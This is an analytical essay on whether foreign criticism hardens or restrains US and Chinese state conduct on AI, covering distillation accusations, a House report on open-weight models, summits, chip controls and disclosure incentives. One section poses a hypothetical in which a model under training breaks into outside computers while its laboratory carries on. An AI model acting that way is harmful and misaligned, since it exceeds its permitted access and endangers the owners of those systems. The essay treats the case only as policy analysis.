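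In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA went public again with an advisory whose title accused "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies" of industrial-scale campaigns. It named six firms, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she hadn't read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

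The commerce ministry's answer was much angrier. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly on computing power. The spokesperson also said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. China offered "constructive and professional discussions" and threatened countermeasures only if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

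Distillation kept spreading. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, government documents and other records, and found that by November it had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry, with official encouragement. But the growth began well before the accusations, and nothing suggests that Chinese developers distilled more because Americans complained. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already described turning about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples.

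Neither the public accusations nor the private meeting changed what Chinese developers did. The meeting produced a slightly better answer than the accusations, since the regulators conceded that some conduct might deserve action. But the account of the meeting comes from an American official, and the talks took place between two public accusations.

Accusing a competitor of copying a product is also mainly a commercial complaint. The exchange is better evidence of how China responds to accusations than of what it would do if foreigners found that one of its models was dangerous.

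### A report written for Washington

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's version (2026) warns that American firms are becoming dependent on cheap Chinese models and accuses Beijing of "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The House Select Committee on China was blunter in its press release, titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

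The chairmen mostly tell Americans to build their own cheap models, track where Chinese ones are running, share information about threats and punish illicit copying. China could do little to satisfy them except sell less. This fits Terman's point that shaming can be meant for an audience at home.

China doesn't seem to have responded to the report in the first two weeks after its publication. Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreigners' access to the country's best models since about June. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and gives national security as the reason for the limits. The chairmen's foreword mentions the plan, so their report can't have caused it, though people might call it backlash if Beijing imposed the limits now.

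The year's accusations had not prevented cooperation either. In late September the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). On the day the chairmen published, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026)).

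### American refusals to sign

The United States has also faced criticism. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined, and Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* reports strong criticism from a range of voices. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry.

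The American position sounded harder a year later, but criticism seems to have had no effect on the policy. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and called some international efforts "a sacrifice of national self-determination". This appeal to sovereignty resembles those that governments make about human rights. Kratsios also said that the administration had stated its position many times before, and Vance's objections came before the criticism of the refusal.

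American conduct since then has been more mixed than the speeches:

- In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing.
- Three days later he ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products.
- In July the United States sent a working-level official to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
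- In October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, while announcing a voluntary accord among six American technology companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three, as well as a pro-growth joint statement on AI that the United States and 34 other countries signed in June. The Trump administration will evidently sign international statements on AI if it agrees with them.

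Britain's position has moved much further. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which people would stay able to intervene in advanced AI, and governments would support incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). The proposal is less than a week old, and neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to have reacted. It sets out rules for everyone and accuses nobody, so it isn't shaming. If a government signs it, though, critics could later quote that promise when shaming the government.

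### Criticism is not the same as an export control

American restrictions on advanced chips have given China a strong reason to make its own. China is responding to the loss of supplies, not to shame, and would want its own chips even if Washington had imposed the restrictions without criticizing it.

Chip restrictions probably also explain some of the distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. On 16 November Washington announced that it would tighten the restrictions further. Anyone who blames American rhetoric for the spread of distillation has to explain why the chip shortage isn't a sufficient cause.

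Criticism and sanctions are hard to separate in practice, because American politicians tend to propose both at once. In April a House committee advanced a bill that would publicly list firms that extract American models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treated that month's White House memo as part of "a new round of technology controls". If officials in Beijing read every accusation as notice of a sanction, they will start preparing for one as soon as they are accused. Their conduct might then worsen after criticism alone, even though the cause was fear of losing chips or customers.

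Comparing similar restrictions would help separate the effect of criticism from that of the restriction itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese spending on domestic chips rises by 30 billion yuan after a restriction that officials publicly denounce China while announcing, and by 28 billion after a similar one they announce quietly. The denunciation would then account for about 2 billion yuan of the increase.

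Researchers could also look at conduct that a chip shortage can't explain. A developer without enough chips has a reason to copy models, but no obvious reason to stop publishing safety tests. If Chinese developers stopped publishing these tests soon after a foreign report used them against China, and no new restriction was on the way, criticism would be the more likely cause.

### What would make hardening likelier

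Criticism from a rival is the most obvious danger. Gruffydd-Jones's earlier experiment on women's rights found a backlash in China against American criticism but not against the African Union's. The finding probably applies only partly to AI, because few people have opinions about how a laboratory should contain a model during training, as most do about how their country treats women. Officials and company executives would matter more than the public, and nobody has run such an experiment on them.

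Blaming a whole nation may also provoke people, though the evidence is thin. In the same experiment, the backlash disappeared when people read that the critic didn't blame the Chinese people, but there was no comparison group for that sentence. In AI, naming companies doesn't fully solve the problem. The September advisory named six firms, and China's ministries still answered on behalf of the country. They had some reason to, because CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the advisory also described distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy.

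A government can also regain some support abroad by presenting criticism as prejudice. In two experiments with 6,739 people in the United States, Búzás and Bassan-Nygate found that shaming reduced support for China and Israel, and that the accused governments could recover some of that support, but not all, by alleging racism. People found the criticism less racist when it denounced racism. The participants were Americans judging foreign countries, so the experiments don't show how people in China would react.

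When a state criticizes a rival in the AI race, the rival has good reason to suspect its motive, even if the criticism is true. If China paused a training run because Americans called it unsafe, American developers would get further ahead. Human rights critics seldom have this problem, since Sweden, for example, gains no advantage over Uganda if Uganda repeals a law. A critic in the race probably also does much the same thing at home, which gives the target the similar and recent examples that made counter-shaming most effective in Chow and Levin's experiments. Their result should carry over well to AI, although it concerns opinion in the critic's country and not the target's conduct.

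Whether the target ever accepted the norm should also matter. Tingley and Tomz found that foreign criticism lowered Americans' approval of a government that had cut emissions by less than it promised. The United States has made no comparable promise about AI, and Kratsios rejects the idea of one. A promise gives critics something to quote, but it may not improve the government's conduct. Hafner-Burton found that, after criticism, countries that had ratified the torture convention killed more people than countries that hadn't.

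Critics of China or the United States could start with what Xi or Trump has already said. Xi called for AI to remain under human control during his September visit to Washington (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), and he and Trump have since agreed on human involvement in military decisions. An accusation based on that agreement would be harder to dismiss as foreign interference than one based on the Paris statement, which Trump's government refused to sign.

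Finally, a government can more easily continue criticized conduct if that conduct is easy to hide. DeMeritt and Conrad found that governments reduced the abuses the UN condemned while other abuses rose, though Strezhnev and colleagues doubt that such patterns prove governments switched from one abuse to another. This reasoning applies to AI better than the data, which concern human rights abuses. When someone is disappeared, the family asks questions, but an unsafe training run may leave only computer logs and a few employees who know what happened. Those employees are in much the same position as people who complain to the UN, and the government could use a published finding to work out which of them to look for.

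### One finding from three publishers

Suppose a laboratory in a leading AI state is training a powerful model when the model breaks into outside computers, and the laboratory continues training without fixing the fault. The same accurate account reaches the laboratory's government in one of three ways: a rival country's legislature publishes it, a joint technical panel that includes the government's own scientists publishes it, or a partner government raises it in private. The table shows what each of the four views would predict.

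| View | Rival's legislature | Joint panel | Partner in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism worsens conduct | The government defends the run, speeds up work and hunts for the source | Less anger, but the scientists who took part may be punished | Least risk, though the source may still suffer |
| Criticism displaces conduct | The next run is secret | The laboratory fixes what the panel can inspect and takes its risks elsewhere | Little reason to hide more from the public, but the partner may hear less next time |
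| Criticism restrains governments | Little effect unless other countries join in | Best chance of new safety rules | Little effect, because nobody else adds pressure |
| The effect depends on the critic | Defiance, especially if the government had been about to tighten its rules | Some effect, because nobody can dismiss it as a rival's attack | Best chance of a change, if the partner has something to withdraw |

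Under all four views, the rival's legislature is unlikely to do much good by acting alone. The views differ most on the private approach, which is weak according to the third and the most promising according to the fourth.

The panel's main advantage is that people can learn something from it. Imagine an official in the target's own government who thinks it equally likely that the run was safe or unsafe. She believes the rival's legislature would publish such an accusation about 90 percent of unsafe runs and 60 percent of safe ones. After reading it, she should put the probability that the run was unsafe at

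*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6*

If she believes the panel would report 80 percent of unsafe runs but only 10 percent of safe ones, the same account from the panel should raise it to

*(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89*

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that she wants to know the answer. An official whose career depends on the laboratory may not want to know it.

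There is a little evidence that joint work influences governments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, leading Chinese AI figures made AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one second to economic growth, by attending the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and signing a global statement on extinction risk. But a scientist takes a much bigger step by signing a finding against her own country's leading laboratory than by signing a statement about general risks that accuses nobody.

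The existing 40-member UN panel on AI might not take that step either. Its co-chairs declined even to recommend policies in its first report because they thought this would politicise its evidence. A panel that needs the agreement of scientists from the state being criticised may also soften its findings or publish them a year late. Governments can also keep their scientists away. The Straits Times reports that China has been expanding travel curbs on top AI staff at private firms.

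Private criticism needs to come from a partner with something to withdraw, and the United States has many such partners. The Netherlands, for example, joined an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains in June and is home to the company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. China's partners have less to withhold, but China wants members for the World AI Cooperation Organization it is setting up, and 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by July. If a few of them asked quietly about an unsafe run, they might achieve more than an American committee would. The talks in Chengdu don't show whether this would work, because the United States raised the matter as a rival.

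Private criticism would also not deter other laboratories, because they would never hear about it. If the fault was common, keeping the criticism private could do more harm than provoking some defiance.

Part of this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give Chinese and American respondents the same account, vary the named publisher at random, and name no publisher for one group. Engineers and officials would be more useful respondents than the general public, if enough of them would answer.

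### What substitution would look like

A government that wanted to avoid further criticism could let its developers publish less. They might leave dangerous tests out of their safety reports, wait longer before announcing a model, or use their strongest models inside the company without telling anyone they exist. They could also move risky work to a military laboratory or another country.

Outsiders would have trouble telling whether developers had become safer or only more secretive. Suppose a country's developers carry out 20 unsafe runs a year and outsiders learn of 10 of them. After a campaign of criticism, outsiders learn of 4. If they still learn of half the runs, the true number has fallen to 8 and the campaign has worked. If developers have become more secretive and outsiders now learn of only a fifth, there are still 20.

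If a developer's electricity use and chip purchases kept growing while its announcements became rare, outsiders would have reason to suspect unannounced models, though they couldn't tell whether those models were unsafe.

Some of the measures under discussion in Beijing would look like this kind of switch. They would cover unreleased models, and one official proposal would make leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts suggested barring the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. But secrecy can increase a great deal without shaming. According to Reuters' sources, officials were worried about security and about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Washington had restricted foreigners' access to American models in June for similar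 reasons.

Hardening isn't always worse for safety. The House chairmen complain that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing. If China stopped releasing such models, criminals would find it harder to misuse them. But American government scientists could test that model because its developer, Zhipu, had released it, and they probably couldn't test an unreleased successor.

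Voluntary disclosure is especially easy to withdraw. An American developer that gives its government early access to a model may stop if a foreign report uses the results. Critics who rely on developers' own safety tests should consider whether their criticism will fall on the developers that publish tests and miss those that publish nothing.

### Accidents and domestic allies

Foreign criticism should be less likely to harden a state's conduct on AI than on most human rights issues, because more of its people are at risk. Police who beat dissidents seldom threaten the majority, and most Ugandans had nothing to fear from a law against gay people. An AI accident, however, could shut down hospitals or banks that everyone uses, including officials and their families. Many people in the country might therefore already agree with the foreign critics.

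The public seems receptive to AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found broad support, with even the less popular forms of regulation scoring above the middle of a seven-point scale. However, the survey didn't measure how people would react if a foreigner demanded regulation. Many Americans also want their country to win the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that American opinion broadly matches the White House's view of AI as a race. An American could therefore want safer AI and still resent China for demanding it.

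Critics would probably have weaker domestic allies in China. The state suppresses dissent, and in a KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. An accident could change those opinions quickly. The COVID-19 experiment is mildly encouraging because the people who rallied behind their government also became more willing to support independent inquiries.

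Fear of AI may already have done more than criticism to change how governments act. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the release of Mythos "spooked officials" in the Trump administration into opening a dialogue with China on AI guardrails. If that is right, nobody had to shame them, and critics may achieve more with convincing evidence of danger than with condemnation.

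Fear can also speed up a race. Mythos alarmed people in China too, and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of a large Chinese cybersecurity firm, concluded that the country needed a Mythos of its own. A government that has reason to slow down when it learns its own model is dangerous may decide to hurry when the dangerous model is a rival's. A critic who publicises frightening results from their own side therefore can't count on the other side becoming more careful.

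Leaders can also try to discredit domestic critics by linking them to a foreign rival. Gambia's president called opponents slaves of the West. In September 2026 The Star carried a report that Trump had said China was driving anger at American data centres. Residents who opposed the centres disputed this. If Beijing campaigned publicly against American data centres, those residents would find it harder to persuade their neighbours that the complaint was their own.
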